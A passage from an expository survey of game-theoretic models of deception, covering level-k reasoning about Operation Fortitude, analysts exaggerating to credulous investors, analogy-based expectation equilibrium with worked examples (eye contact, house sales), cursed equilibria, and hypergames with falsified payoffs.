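In equilibrium, the sophisticated Senders announce each place half the time and attack Calais a quarter of the time, whatever they have announced. Of every 100 Senders, 50 announce Calais. Ten truth-tellers and 10 sophisticated Senders in this group attack Calais, so 40 per cent of "Calais" announcements precede an attack there. An attack on Calais also follows 40 per cent of "Normandy" announcements, with liars taking the place of truth-tellers. The sophisticated Receivers offset the believers and inverters in a similar way. They defend Normandy three times in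 seven after hearing "Calais" and two times in seven after hearing "Normandy", so 40 per cent of all Receivers defend Normandy in both cases.

These are the probabilities from the standard equilibrium, so every kind of Sender earns 0.6 and every kind of Receiver loses 0.6. A believer still takes the announcement literally, but this does him no harm because the announcement no longer carries any information. The sophisticated players protect the naive ones without intending to, but only if there are enough sophisticated players. With these payoffs, limited Senders can make up at most 40 per cent of Senders, because they all attack Calais and a larger share would make attacks there too common for sophisticated Senders to offset. Believers and inverters can each make up at most 40 per cent of Receivers.

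This kind of protection assumes that each Receiver acts for himself. When Receivers decide by majority vote, one who sees through a misleading message is still bound by the majority's decision. Landi and Colucci (2006), in *Rational and boundedly rational behavior in sender receiver games*, studied a similar mixture in which Receivers vote this way and have interests opposed to the Sender's. They found that every pure-strategy equilibrium was consistent with a successful attempt to mislead the voters, and they related these equilibria to the message Osama bin Laden released just before the 2004 American presidential election.

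### Analysts and credulous investors

Naive Receivers also change the outcome when the Sender hides a fact, rather than a plan as in the attack game. In the standard model, an analyst who wants investors to overvalue a share can only be vague, and investors are right on average. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) adds investors who believe whatever the analyst reports, alongside sophisticated ones who know her strategy.

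Suppose a share is worth 50, the analyst wants the market's average estimate to be 2 above the true value, and one investor in five is credulous. In equilibrium she reports 60. Credulous investors believe her, while sophisticated investors know that she always adds 10 and infer 50. The average estimate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52, which is what she wants, so she has no reason to report anything else. In general, if the true value is *x*, her bias is *b* and the credulous share is *α*, she reports *x* + *b*/*α*.

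The analyst systematically deceives the credulous investors, who overestimate the value by 10 every time, and she benefits from their error. The fewer of them there are, the more each one is misled. If only one investor in ten were credulous, she would have to report 70 to bring the average estimate up to 52. Sophisticated investors benefit from the presence of credulous ones because they now learn the exact value instead of an interval. Unlike the standard model, this model also explains why analysts exaggerate upwards.

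The presence of credulous investors affects the case for regulation. In the standard model, a bank that owns both a research department and an investment-banking business gains nothing on average from its analysts' bias, and would want to separate the two so that investors could trust its research. Kartik and his co-authors point out that if some investors are credulous, the bank profits from the conflict of interest, and the law may need to require the separation.

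The benefit to the analyst is less clear when she advises a single investor who may or may not be credulous. Her report follows the same formula, but she now cares about how far each possible estimate is from 52, not about their average. If her loss is the square of that distance, she loses (52 − 50)² = 4 when the investor is sophisticated and (60 − 52)² = 64 when he is credulous. With a one-in-five chance that he is credulous, her average loss is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 64 = 16, and a credulous investor is still wrong by 10 every time. She would be better off if she were unable to lie, because she would lose only 4 if both kinds of investor could rely on her to tell the truth. But she can't simply start telling the truth, because a sophisticated investor would hear 50 and infer 40.

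These reports can be as high as the analyst likes. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, examined what happens when there is a highest possible value. Consider again the analyst who advises one investor about a share whose quality is between 0 and 1, and who wants him to buy 0.1 more than he should. She can exaggerate by *b*/*α* only until her reports come close to 1. Above some level of quality, she sends the highest report for every share, and a sophisticated investor can no longer tell them apart. Their formulas give these results:

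| Chance that the investor is credulous | Amount she adds | Highest quality at which she adds it | Average squared error, sophisticated investor | Average squared error, credulous investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (standard model) | – | – | 0.031 | – |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.004 | 0.087 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.001 | 0.035 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.90 | – | 0.009 |

At 30 per cent, a credulous investor does slightly worse than if he ignored the analyst and always bought 0.5, which would give him an error of 0.083. But investors do better when all of them are credulous than when all are sophisticated, because with credulous investors the analyst exaggerates only a little and doesn't need to be vague.

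Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that teaching investors to be suspicious could backfire. Those who were taught would benefit, but as credulous investors became rarer, the analyst would exaggerate more to those who remained, and sophisticated investors would learn less. Reducing the analyst's bias would not reduce the information she conveys. Having more sophisticated players thus leaves the naive worse off here, whereas it can protect them in the attack game.

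These conclusions depend on which equilibrium the players reach. When few investors are credulous, the standard equilibria with vague intervals also exist. But they require a sophisticated investor to take an unexpected report that is slightly too low as a sign that quality is higher than usual, which Ottaviani and Squintani find implausible.

Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, avoids some of this difficulty by also including Senders who always tell the truth. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, observes that every message then occurs in equilibrium, so the investor never has to interpret one he thought impossible. Chen's model, like the others, produces exaggeration by Senders and scepticism among Receivers. In it, a bolder claim can also lead a rational Receiver to a more moderate action. This could happen if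 exaggerators concentrate on the boldest claims, which makes a slightly more modest claim more likely to be honest.

Level-k reasoning leads to a simpler rule, in which a Sender at level *k* exaggerates by *k* times her bias and a Receiver at level *k* subtracts the same amount. With a bias of 2 and a true value of 50, a level-1 analyst reports 52 because she expects the investor to believe her, and a level-2 analyst reports 54 because she expects the investor to subtract 2. A level-1 investor who hears 54 infers 52, as the level-2 analyst intended. But a level-2 investor who hears 52 from a level-1 analyst subtracts 4 and undervalues the share at 48. The exaggeration here depends on how far the analyst thinks ahead, whereas in the equilibrium with credulous investors it depends on how rare those investors are.

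### Exaggeration that deceives nobody

An analyst may exaggerate just as much when no investor is credulous. Lying can be costly in itself because she risks an audit, spends time falsifying figures or dislikes being dishonest. Suppose her bias is still 2 and her cost of lying is 0.2 times the square of the exaggeration. In an example from Kartik and colleagues, where values start at 0 and have no upper limit, the exaggeration grows with the true value towards the bias divided by this cost factor, 2/0.2 = 10. At that point, the cost of exaggerating slightly more equals the benefit of a slightly higher estimate. If the true value is 50, she reports almost 60, much as she did when one investor in five was credulous. But now every investor infers 50, so she incurs a cost of nearly 20 without misleading anyone.

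As before, she can't just stop exaggerating, because investors would discount a true report too. Kartik shows that when there is a highest possible value, almost every Sender exaggerates, and those with the highest values cluster at the top reports. Reports are close to the truth when Senders lose a lot by lying, but are extremely inflated and convey little when they lose almost nothing. The Receiver is right on average in both cases.

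The two explanations, lying costs and credulous Receivers, are hard to tell apart from the reports alone. Kartik points out that a possibly credulous Receiver affects the Sender much as a cost of lying does, because a credulous Receiver overreacts to reports that go too far. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani add that the Receiver need not be credulous, as long as the Sender thinks he might be. A researcher therefore has to look at what the Receivers do to find out whether anyone has been deceived.

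### Does the model assume too much?

Critics can object that a level-k model explains deception by assuming it. The modeller chooses the anchor and the shares of each type, and different choices produce different behaviour. In the attack game, the example with Fortitude shares is close to the point where the sophisticated Sender's best choice changes. If success at Calais were worth 1.7 instead of 1.5, a feint at Normandy would earn 0.5 × 1.7 = 0.85, and she would prefer it. If inverters outnumbered believers, she would tell the truth. A critic could say that the model has not explained why the Allies chose a bluff, because it can also produce a double bluff or a reverse feint, depending on shares that nobody measured in 1944.

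The anchor matters even more. Suppose limited players in the attack game started from random choices, as they do in level-k models without messages. A level-1 Sender would attack Calais for the larger prize, and a level-1 Receiver would defend it because he has more to lose there. Expecting that defense, a level-2 Sender would attack Normandy and win against a level-1 Receiver. This reproduces the result of D-Day, but the fake army influences neither player.

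Crawford does use the random anchor for betting. In a game that Isabelle Brocas and colleagues designed, three states, A, B and C, are equally likely. If both players bet, the first gets 25 in A, 5 in B and 20 in C, while the second gets 0, 30 and 5. If either refuses, both get 10. The first player learns only whether the state is C, and the second learns only whether it is A. Suppose the first player knows that the state is A or B. At level 1, she assumes that her opponent bets at random, so she expects an average of (25 + 5)/2 = 15 if the bet goes ahead, and she bets. But the second player will refuse in state A, where he knows he would get 0, so the bet can go ahead only in state B, where she gets 5. At level 2, she sees this and refuses. The level-1 error resembles gullibility, although nobody has sent her a message.

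Crawford replies that experiments restrict these choices. In games that are new to them, people tend to follow level-k rules with only a few steps, so a modeller can't assume whatever reasoning would fit the case. He adds that level-k players often behave as equilibrium predicts in simple games and depart from it systematically in harder ones. This is a better defence of the steps than of the literal anchor, for which he relies on intuition and on evidence he calls limited.

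Some of Crawford's results also need less information than the objection suggests. In the attack game, all the limited players fall into four groups, so the exact distribution of levels doesn't matter. Whatever the groups' shares, in an equilibrium without randomising, a sophisticated Sender can fool a sophisticated Receiver only at the less valuable target. Evidence could contradict that prediction, but the stories that illustrate it are a weak test, because Crawford started from Operation Fortitude, and the ambush on the Huarong Road, which he added later, comes from a novel.

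## What if players know each other's behaviour only on average?

In the example with Crawford's limited players, a believer who hears "Normandy" defends Normandy and loses at Calais every time. He could learn of his mistake from a short record of past attacks. Other mistakes persist even when the victim has seen the record, because his knowledge is accurate but too general for the case he faces.

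Ettinger and Jehiel illustrate this with the Grimms' tale of the wolf and the seven young kids. A mother goat teaches her kids to recognise the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. They turn him away first because of his voice and then because of his feet, so he learns what they are checking. He returns with a soft voice and flour on his feet, and they let him in. The kids' rule usually works, since a visitor with a soft voice and white feet is rarely the wolf. It fails against a wolf who knows the test, and the kids don't take into account that they have revealed it.

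In *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium* (2005), Jehiel defined an equilibrium for players who know each other's behaviour only on average. He and Ettinger then added uncertainty about what kind of opponent a player is facing, so the player can be deceived about it.

### Averages that are correct

Jehiel groups together situations in which a player's opponent may have to move, and calls each group an analogy class. The player knows how often the opponent takes each action across the class as a whole, but not how that frequency varies between situations in the class. The opponent must have the same actions available in every situation in a class, because otherwise the frequencies couldn't be averaged.

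In an analogy-based expectation equilibrium, each player knows these averages correctly, assumes that the average applies in every situation in the class, and best-responds to that picture. If situation *h* occurs with frequency *w*(*h*) and the opponent takes some action there with probability σ(*h*), the player expects that action with probability

β = Σ *w*(*h*)σ(*h*) / Σ *w*(*h*),

where both sums run over the situations in the class. Suppose an employee works 90 per cent of the time on 80 supervised days and 10 per cent of the time on 20 unsupervised days. A manager who puts all 100 days in one class expects him to work (80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1)/100 = 74 per cent of the time. The figure is right, and more data of the same kind would confirm it, but it badly overstates what he does when she leaves him alone. Common situations dominate the average, and how common they are depends partly on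 the players' own strategies.

If every class contains a single situation, the players' expectations are correct in each one, and the concept reduces to a standard equilibrium. With larger classes, the manager could imagine many patterns that average 74 per cent. In the survey *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, Jehiel argues that she will settle on the simplest, in which the employee behaves the same way every day.

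He thinks people learn the averages. Many groups each play the game once, and newcomers see only the pooled frequencies from earlier plays. They respond to these, and their choices become data for the next generation. If behaviour settles down, the result is an analogy-based expectation equilibrium.

### Looking somebody in the eye

Ettinger and Jehiel's manipulator, who finds eye contact a slight effort, now meets an observer who knows others' behaviour only on average. A share *m* of people are not manipulative, and they look others in the eye in every encounter because they like to. Manipulative people do so only in the share *s* of encounters where it might benefit them. In those encounters, the observer has to decide whether to trust the other person. She knows when she is in one because she has nothing to decide in the others.

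She also knows how often each kind of person makes eye contact, but only as an average over all encounters. For genuine people the average is 1, and for manipulators it is *s*. When somebody looks her in the eye, Bayes' rule therefore tells her that he is genuine with probability

*m* / (*m* + *s*(1 − *m*)).

With *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.2, this is 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68. Suppose she gains 2 by trusting a genuine person and loses 3 by trusting a manipulator, so she trusts anyone she thinks is at least 60% likely to be genuine. She therefore trusts him and expects to gain about 0.4. But everybody looks her in the eye in the encounters where she has to decide, so she learns nothing from it, and the true probability that he is genuine is still 0.3. On average she loses 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5.

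Her figure of 0.68 is nevertheless correct for the data she has. In 1,000 encounters, all 300 genuine people make eye contact, and manipulators do so in 140 of their 700 encounters. Genuine people therefore account for 68 per cent of the 440 cases of eye contact. Her mistake is to apply this figure to the 200 encounters in which she has a decision to make, where 60 genuine people and 140 manipulators all make eye contact. A Receiver who knew the Sender's strategy would have beliefs that average to the prior of 0.3. Hers average 0.68 in these encounters, so the manipulators systematically deceive her.

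The trick stops working if manipulators use it too widely. She trusts only if 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7*s*) is at least 0.6, so *s* can be at most 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29. For any threshold *t* above *m*, the limit on *s* is *m*(1 − *t*)/(*t*(1 − *m*)).

Above the limit, manipulators have to make eye contact less often. If *s* is 0.5, they do so in four out of seven of the encounters where it might benefit them, which keeps her belief at exactly 0.6. She then trusts just often enough to offset their effort. Her belief is still too high, since only 43 per cent of the people who look at her in these encounters are genuine, but the manipulators no longer gain from it.

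In the standard equilibrium, she knows how people behave in the encounters that matter. Manipulators then make eye contact in two out of seven of those encounters, so 60 per cent of the people who look at her are genuine. On average, she neither gains nor loses by trusting them. The manipulators gain nothing from the eye contact, which was Ettinger and Jehiel's complaint about the standard approach.

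### Judging the person and overlooking the situation

Social psychologists call the observer's mistake the fundamental attribution error, Lee Ross's 1977 term for the tendency to explain what people do by their character and to underrate the situation they are in. In an experiment that Ross ran with Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz, some Stanford students wrote difficult quiz questions about obscure things they happened to know and put them to others. The answerers knew that the questioners could ask whatever they liked, but after doing badly they still consistently rated themselves below the questioners.

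The observer makes the same kind of error when she treats eye contact as a fact about the person and overlooks that a manipulator would make an effort in this encounter. Ettinger and Jehiel's version is more extreme than the psychologists', because the observer gives the situation no weight at all within an analogy class, and more precise, because it specifies the size of her mistake.

The same reasoning offers an answer to the first puzzle about Operation Fortitude. Suppose that armies gather opposite their real target in nine operations out of ten, and that in the tenth the attacker can build a convincing dummy army somewhere else. An officer who pools all ten will put the chance of an attack at 90 per cent wherever he sees tents and landing craft. The Germans had no record of what a fake army at Calais meant, but they presumably knew where armies usually gather. Jehiel notes that no situation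 recurs exactly, so people have to pool data from different ones to learn anything. The second puzzle remains, because an officer who reasons this way would have believed just as readily in a dummy army opposite Normandy, and the Allies could then have taken Calais.

### A reputation worth having in a zero-sum game

In standard theory, a reputation helps a player when she would benefit from being able to commit herself, as the chain store would from committing to price wars. Commitment has no value against a rational opponent in a zero-sum game, but Ettinger and Jehiel construct a zero-sum game in which a false reputation still helps.

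Row and Column play the following game twice. The numbers are Row's winnings, which Column pays.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5 | 3 |
| **Down** | 0 | 7 |

In the standard equilibrium, Row plays Up with probability 7/9 and Column plays Left with probability 4/9 in both rounds. Column loses 35/9 a round, or about 7.8 in total, and her strategy guarantees that she loses no more than that on average.

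Now suppose half of all Row players are rational and half are coarse. A coarse Row player knows only how often Column plays Left across both rounds. Column can distinguish the two kinds of Row player in her data, but she knows only each kind's average behaviour across both rounds. In the equilibrium that Ettinger and Jehiel describe, the coarse Row player plays Up twice, and the rational one plays Up and then Down. Column plays Left in the first round. In the second, she plays Right if she saw Up and Left if she saw Down.

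The coarse Row player sees that Column plays Left half the time. He therefore expects Up to earn (5 + 3)/2 = 4 and Down to earn 7/2 = 3.5, so he always plays Up.

Column knows that coarse players always play Up and that rational ones play it half the time. She thinks Row is equally likely to be either, so before the first round she expects Up with probability 3/4. She expects to lose 3.75 if she plays Left and 4 if she plays Right, so she chooses Left. When Row plays Up, her probability that he is coarse rises from 1/2 to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, and she expects Up again with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. She now expects to lose about 4.2 with Left and about 3.7 with Right, so she switches to Right.

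Both kinds of Row player open with Up, however, so she has learned nothing. The table compares her expectations with what happens:

| | Her estimate of Up | True frequency of Up | Her choice | Her average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 3/4 | 1 | Left | 5 |
| Second round | 5/6 | 1/2 | Right | 5 |

The rational Row player wins 5 and then 7. If he had opened with Down, he would have won nothing in the first round and at most 5 in the second. Column loses 10 on average, although she could have limited her loss to 7.8 without knowing anything about him. She gives up this protection because, given what she believes about the two kinds of player, she expects to lose only about 7.1 with her plan.

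In their 2005 version, Ettinger and Jehiel give Row a third action, which wins 5.5 against Left and 0 against Right. The rational Row player then gives up the extra half point in the first round for a reputation that lets him win 7 in the second. Column reasons about her opponent and applies Bayes' rule correctly, but she gets less than the value of the game. Ettinger and Jehiel contrast this with Crawford's model, where every sophisticated player gets at least that value.

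### Selling a house

The main application in Ettinger and Jehiel's article is a house sale. The seller has advertised the house either at the market price or at a higher one. When a buyer visits, she tells him whether the heating needs small repairs, and she takes a little off the price if she admits that it does. Then she tells him whether somebody else is interested. He can't check either statement before he accepts or refuses.

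At the market price he always accepts. At the high price, his decision depends on whether the other buyer exists. If there is one and he refuses, he loses the house and has to look elsewhere. If there isn't, he can refuse, keep bargaining and get the house for much less. Suppose that, compared with looking elsewhere, buying now leaves him 2,000 euros better off and successful bargaining leaves him 10,000 better off. He should then buy now only if the chance that the other buyer exists is above 80 per cent.

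Honest sellers always tell the truth, while opportunists say whatever serves them. At the market price, an opportunist never mentions the heating, because the sale is safe and she would gain nothing from a discount. At the high price, in the equilibrium that Ettinger and Jehiel study, she always says that the heating needs repairs and that there is another buyer, whether or not either is true.

The buyer knows how often honest sellers and opportunists make each statement, but he pools sales at both prices. Suppose that half of all sellers are honest, half of all houses need repairs, half have a second buyer, and one in ten is on sale at the high price, all independently of each other. Over all sales, opportunists then mention the heating only one time in ten, whereas honest sellers mention it half the time. A seller who admits to a defect therefore seems honest. Out of 1,000 sales at the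 high price, these are the ones in which the seller makes both statements:

| | As the buyer sees it | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sellers | 125 | 125 |
| Opportunists | 50 | 500 |
| Chance that the seller is honest | 71% | 20% |
| Chance of another buyer | 86% | 60% |

He accepts because 86 per cent is above his threshold. Refusing would give him a 40 per cent chance of the bargain and leave him 4,000 euros better off on average, so the mistake costs him 2,000 euros.

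An opportunist needs the remark about the heating. If she mentioned only the rival, the buyer would see about a 22 per cent chance that she was honest and a 61 per cent chance that the rival existed, and he would refuse. If she said that nobody else was interested, he would think she was honest, believe her and refuse. The trick also hurts honest sellers. If an honest seller has working heating and a second buyer, she tells the truth about both, but the buyer doesn't believe her.

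With these numbers, the trick works as long as fewer than one sale in six is at the high price. If high prices were more common, opportunists would mention defects too often in the pooled data for the buyer to take the remark as a sign of honesty. The trick is unnecessary if more than six sellers in seven are honest, because the buyer then believes the claim about a rival even without the remark about the heating.

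A fully rational buyer would take the remark about the heating as a warning, because at the high price it comes mostly from opportunists. An opportunist facing such a buyer would have to vary what she says about the heating, and she could never be sure of a sale. Ettinger and Jehiel conclude from the comparison that people should be suspicious when somebody makes a small sacrifice early on that later brings them a large benefit.

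### Who can deceive whom?

The house buyer could avoid the trap by understanding either more or less than he does. If he didn't distinguish honest sellers from opportunists, no remark about the heating could change his opinion of this seller. He would put the chance of a rival at 75 per cent and refuse. Ettinger and Jehiel conclude that the best targets are "neither too smart nor too dumb". This type of deception needs a victim who has only a coarse knowledge of situations but recognises that people differ in character.

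Their working paper describes a game in which the extra understanding costs the victim money. Two people divide 400 by taking turns. Each can concede 100 to the other, or call a mediator who splits what is left equally and charges the caller 7 per cent of it. Fully rational players would call the mediator immediately. Suppose that one first mover in three is coarse and always concedes, and that the second mover knows only how often each kind concedes on average. In one equilibrium, a rational first mover concedes once, the second mover takes this as a sign of generosity and concedes in return, and the first mover then calls the mediator. He gets 186, instead of the 172 he would get by calling at the start. The second mover averages about 214. If he had lumped all first movers together, he would have called the mediator after the first concession and got 229.

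The deceiver has to understand how the victim responds in each situation. Another game in the working paper shows what happens to players who don't. An employee first works or shirks while his employer watches. She then either delegates, in which case he shirks in both remaining periods, or pays for close control, in which case he works in both. Two in three employees are coarse. They know only how often employers delegate overall, so they don't realise that their first move matters, and they shirk. The rational employees work at first, so the employer delegates to them and controls the rest.

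Coarse employees therefore work in two periods out of three, and rational ones in one out of three. An employer who knows only these averages thinks coarse employees work harder. When an employee works in the first period, her estimate of the probability that he is coarse rises from 2/3 to 4/5, and she delegates to him. But no coarse employee works in the first period, so he is rational and about to shirk. She earns 1 from him over the whole game, and would have earned 3 if she had chosen control. Ettinger and Jehiel compare him to a swindler who begins by being more honest than an honest person would be.

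Jehiel's survey extends this to a long probation period followed by a much longer period of employment. The employees are now all rational, but some are patient and others impatient. Impatient ones shirk throughout probation, and patient ones work for about half of it, just enough to be free to shirk later. A moderate number of experienced employers, who control everybody, helps the coarse ones. Patient employees then work more overall, which makes them harder to tell from the supposed hard workers, so they have to work more during probation. But if nearly all employers are experienced, nearly all employees are controlled and work. The few coarse employers conclude that people work hard by nature, and they delegate to employees who will shirk.

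### Cursed players

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's *Cursed Equilibrium* (2005), developed independently of Jehiel's concept, describes a related mistake. Cursed players know how often others take each action but don't fully account for how those actions depend on private information. Suppose half of all used cars are good and worth 3,000 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth 1,000. At a fixed price of 1,800, owners of good cars refuse to sell and owners of bad cars agree. A fully cursed buyer knows that half of all owners agree, but doesn't connect an owner's agreement to the quality of the car. He expects a car worth 2,000 on average, so he offers to buy and gets one worth 1,000.

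Ettinger and Jehiel point out that full cursedness is the special case of Jehiel's concept in which a player pools exactly the situations her own information doesn't let her tell apart. Eyster and Rabin also allow for partly cursed players, whose expectations lie between fully cursed and correct ones. But their concept applies to games in which everybody moves once, at the same time. The car buyer makes a costly mistake, but he sees no move that could change his beliefs, so nobody has influenced them.

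Later versions extend cursedness to games with several stages. In Meng-Jhang Fong, Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey's *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (2023), a player who sees an action moves only part of the way from her old belief to the one that Bayes' rule would give. Her new belief is χ times the old one plus 1 − χ times the Bayesian one, where χ measures how cursed she is. Unlike Ettinger and Jehiel's observer, she would not be fooled by eye contact that everybody makes, since her old belief and the Bayesian one are both 0.3. But an enemy informant could exploit her because she reacts too little to revealing actions. If she gives the informant a 60 per cent chance of being a friend and then catches the informant in a lie that no friend would tell, her belief should fall to zero, but with χ = 0.5 it falls only to 30 per cent.

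In Shani Cohen and Shengwu Li's *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), players draw inferences from events they have observed but neglect what they could learn from events that are still hypothetical, such as winning an auction. Such a player would interpret eye contact correctly once she had seen it. Of these concepts, only Ettinger and Jehiel's lets a deceiver raise his victim's trust with a signal that is uninformative in the situation where he uses it.

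### Do the analogy classes decide the result?

The modeller has to choose the analogy classes, just as a level-k modeller has to choose an anchor. The deceptions above would disappear if the house buyer kept separate figures for expensive houses, and if the observer kept separate figures for encounters in which she has a decision to make. A critic can therefore say that Ettinger and Jehiel picked the classes that make the deceptions work.

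The modeller is free to choose only how players group situations. The averages must then match what people actually do, which is why eye contact stops being profitable when *s* exceeds 0.29 and why the remark about the heating fails when high prices are common. Jehiel adds that game theorists already make a similar choice when they specify what each player can observe, and that the application should guide both choices.

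How well it can guide them depends on where the classes come from. In some markets, outsiders publish the pooled figures, as when auction sites disclose past bids without saying who made them, so a researcher can look the classes up. Huck, Jehiel and Rutter (2011) decided whether players in their experiment saw separate or pooled figures for two games, and in the main treatments players behaved broadly as the theory predicts. Ettinger and Jehiel have since tested their theory of deception in the laboratory.

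Jehiel's other two interpretations give the modeller more freedom in choosing how players group situations. People may group them by the features that stand out most, which fits the quiz experiment but could also fit many other groupings. Or they may have all the raw data and simplify it to make learning manageable. Jehiel acknowledges that there is still no full theory of how they would do this, and almost all applications so far take the classes as given.

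The learning story also fits the house sale less well than the auction site. Somebody has to find out after each sale whether the seller was an opportunist to know that opportunists mention defects in a tenth of all sales. Ettinger and Jehiel assume that everyone's type is revealed after each round. The buyer's figures must then include each seller's true character, which is hard to discover, but omit the price of the house, which was advertised. The buyer is more likely to have ignored the price than to have had no access to it, so this example depends on the psychological explanation.

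The theory also does not always predict deception, even once the classes are fixed. In the game with the mediator, both players calling him at every opportunity is also an equilibrium. If nobody ever concedes, the averages contain no concessions, so even a coarse player has no reason to make one.

A more basic objection is that the victims never think about motives. The employer could work out from the employee's payoffs that he will shirk as soon as she delegates, whatever he did in the first period. Ettinger and Jehiel say that she doesn't know his objectives and knows only the averages. This is plausible for somebody who relies on statistics about strangers, but less so for the house buyer, who knows that some sellers are opportunists and could ask himself what one of them would say about the heating when the price is high.

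## What if a player is wrong about the game itself?

Ettinger and Jehiel's employer doesn't know what her employee wants, so she relies on averages. Other players think they know the whole game but are mistaken about it. They may misjudge what an outcome is worth, overlook a move, or misunderstand what causes what. Anyone who creates such a mistake can exploit it, even if the victim reasons perfectly from it.

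### Each player solves the game she sees

In 1977 the operational researcher Peter Bennett proposed the hypergame, a collection of games, one for each player's view of the conflict. For every pair of players *p* and *q*, the modeller lists the strategies that *q* thinks *p* has and how *q* thinks *p* ranks the outcomes (Davis, 2016, *Deception in Game Theory*). Each player then solves the game as she sees it. A player in a hypergame can be certain of something false, whereas in the games with private information described so far, a player who doesn't know something at least knows the possibilities and their probabilities.

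In Davis's example, a man and a woman each choose a film without consulting the other. Both want to go together, but he prefers film A and she prefers film B. He knows of only these two films and works out an equilibrium in which he goes to A two times in three. She knows of a third film, which she prefers to A or B with or without him, so she goes to that. He is wrong about the moves available to her, and he will find out on the first evening, when she turns up at neither A nor B.

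In war, being wrong about the game even once can be decisive. Davis lists the fall of France in 1940 among the conflicts that researchers have studied as hypergames. French planners had largely ruled out a major armoured attack through the Ardennes, and when the Germans attacked there, the French realised their mistake too late to respond.

Davis also credits hypergames with some successful predictions, but these predictions are weak evidence. On 11 and 12 January 1991, Wang and Hipel used a hypergame to predict that American-led forces would bomb Iraq and then invade on the ground, and that Iraq would respond with Scud missiles and non-conventional weapons. The bombing began within days, but many people already expected an attack because the United Nations had set 15 January as the deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait. Iraq also did not use chemical weapons against the coalition.

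### Changing one number in the attack game

A small change to the attack game shows how a deceiver can profit from a false payoff. Success at Calais is really worth 1.5 to the Sender, but she has led the Receiver to think it is worth 4. The table gives her payoffs, and he loses whatever she wins:

| | Defend Normandy | Defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack Calais** | 1.5 (he sees 4) | 0 |
| **Attack Normandy** | 0 | 1 |

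The Receiver solves the game he sees, so he defends Normandy with probability 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and Calais with probability 0.8. The Sender knows what he sees, so she can work this out. Attacking Calais would earn her an average of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, and attacking Normandy would earn her 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. She therefore always attacks Normandy, and averages 0.8 instead of the 0.6 she would get in the equilibrium of the true game.

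Only she is best-responding, since he would always defend Normandy if he knew her strategy. His strategy is part of an equilibrium only in the game he mistakenly thinks he is playing.

The Receiver won't realize from his losses that he is wrong about the game. He never learns how much he would lose from an attack on an undefended Calais, because she never attacks there. He also loses 0.8 on average, which is what he expected from the false game. But if they played many times, he would notice that she never attacks Calais, when he expected her to do so one time in five.

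This suggests another reading of the fake army in the Thames Estuary. Crawford treats it as an announcement of where the Allies will attack, which the Germans should ignore. It may instead have worked as false evidence of how strong the Allies were. A large army in south-east England makes it more dangerous to leave Calais undefended, so a German commander who believes in the army has a reason to strengthen Calais even if he ignores everything the Allies seem to say about their plans. However, this raises the first puzzle again, because the Germans still had to believe in an army that the Allies had every reason to fake.

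The second puzzle also remains. If the Sender could convince the Receiver that success at Calais was worth only 0.5, he would defend Normandy two-thirds of the time, and she could attack Calais and earn 2/3 × 1.5 = 1. To explain why the Allies didn't try this, we also have to assume that some false impressions are easier to create than others. It was probably easier to display dummy tanks than to persuade the Germans that the shortest crossing was of little use.

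### Which payoffs should a deceiver falsify?

Two master's theses from the United States Air Force Institute of Technology treat this as a design problem. Poston (2015), in *Generation of Strategies for Environmental Deception in Two-Player Normal-Form Games*, studies an attacker and a defender with three actions each. The defender's payoff is the share of his equipment that still works after the attack, and the attacker's is the share destroyed. The defender can alter any of the payoffs the attacker sees, as long as the changes total no more than a fixed budget. Poston's example of changing what an attacker sees is an aircraft that releases flares to confuse a missile. Poston assumes that the attacker believes what she sees and plays the equilibrium of the false game.

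His simplest method is to pick an outcome the deceiver would like and alter the payoffs around it until it looks like an equilibrium in pure strategies. In the attack game, the Sender would like the Receiver to defend Calais while she attacks Normandy. Suppose she convinces him that if she attacked Normandy, his defence there would fail and he would lose 1.1, when he would really lose nothing. Defending Calais then seems better to him wherever she attacks, because he would lose 0 instead of 1.5 if she attacked Calais, and 1 instead of 1.1 if she attacked Normandy. He always defends Calais, and she always attacks Normandy and wins 1. This changes one payoff by 1.1, whereas inflating the value of Calais took a change of 2.5 and won her only 0.8.

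The Receiver now has very little reason to notice his mistake. He correctly predicts that she will attack Normandy, and he loses exactly what he expected to lose. He could discover the truth only by defending Normandy, which looks pointless to him.

Poston grades deceptions by how believable they are. If a deception is highly believable, the victim never receives a payoff that it misrepresented, whatever they do. If it is moderately believable, the victim receives such a payoff only by departing from the equilibrium of the false game. By this standard, inflating the value of Calais is more believable than the lie about defending Normandy, because the Sender never attacks Calais. But the grades are based only on payoffs, and victims can also learn from their opponent's moves. If the game were repeated, the Receiver would suspect the lie about Calais before the one about Normandy.

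A deceiver has to risk more to gain more. If the Sender attacks Calais with probability 0.4, as in the true equilibrium, she earns 0.6 whatever the Receiver believes, so her payoff doesn't depend on whether the deception works. If she relies on the deception and always attacks Normandy, a Receiver who sees through it can hold her payoff to 0.

Davis looks for sets of false payoffs that balance the deceiver's benefit, cost and risk. He tests the method on a game with seven actions for each player, based on the output of an air-combat simulator. Many of the deceptions carry no risk by his measure, because the victim either could do nothing after discovering the deception or could expose it only by deliberately choosing a strategy that looked worse to him, as the Receiver would by defending Normandy. But each of the seven efficient solutions falsifies at least 94 of the game's 98 payoffs, and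 it is hard to imagine a real deceiver controlling so many impressions at once. Davis describes several techniques that might reduce the number.

Both theses also depend on the victim taking the payoffs at face value. Once he suspects that someone may have altered them, the payoffs he sees become a signal, like Ann's bet. That signal systematically deceives him only if he misjudges how often a deceiver would produce it.

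### Mistakes that nobody tests

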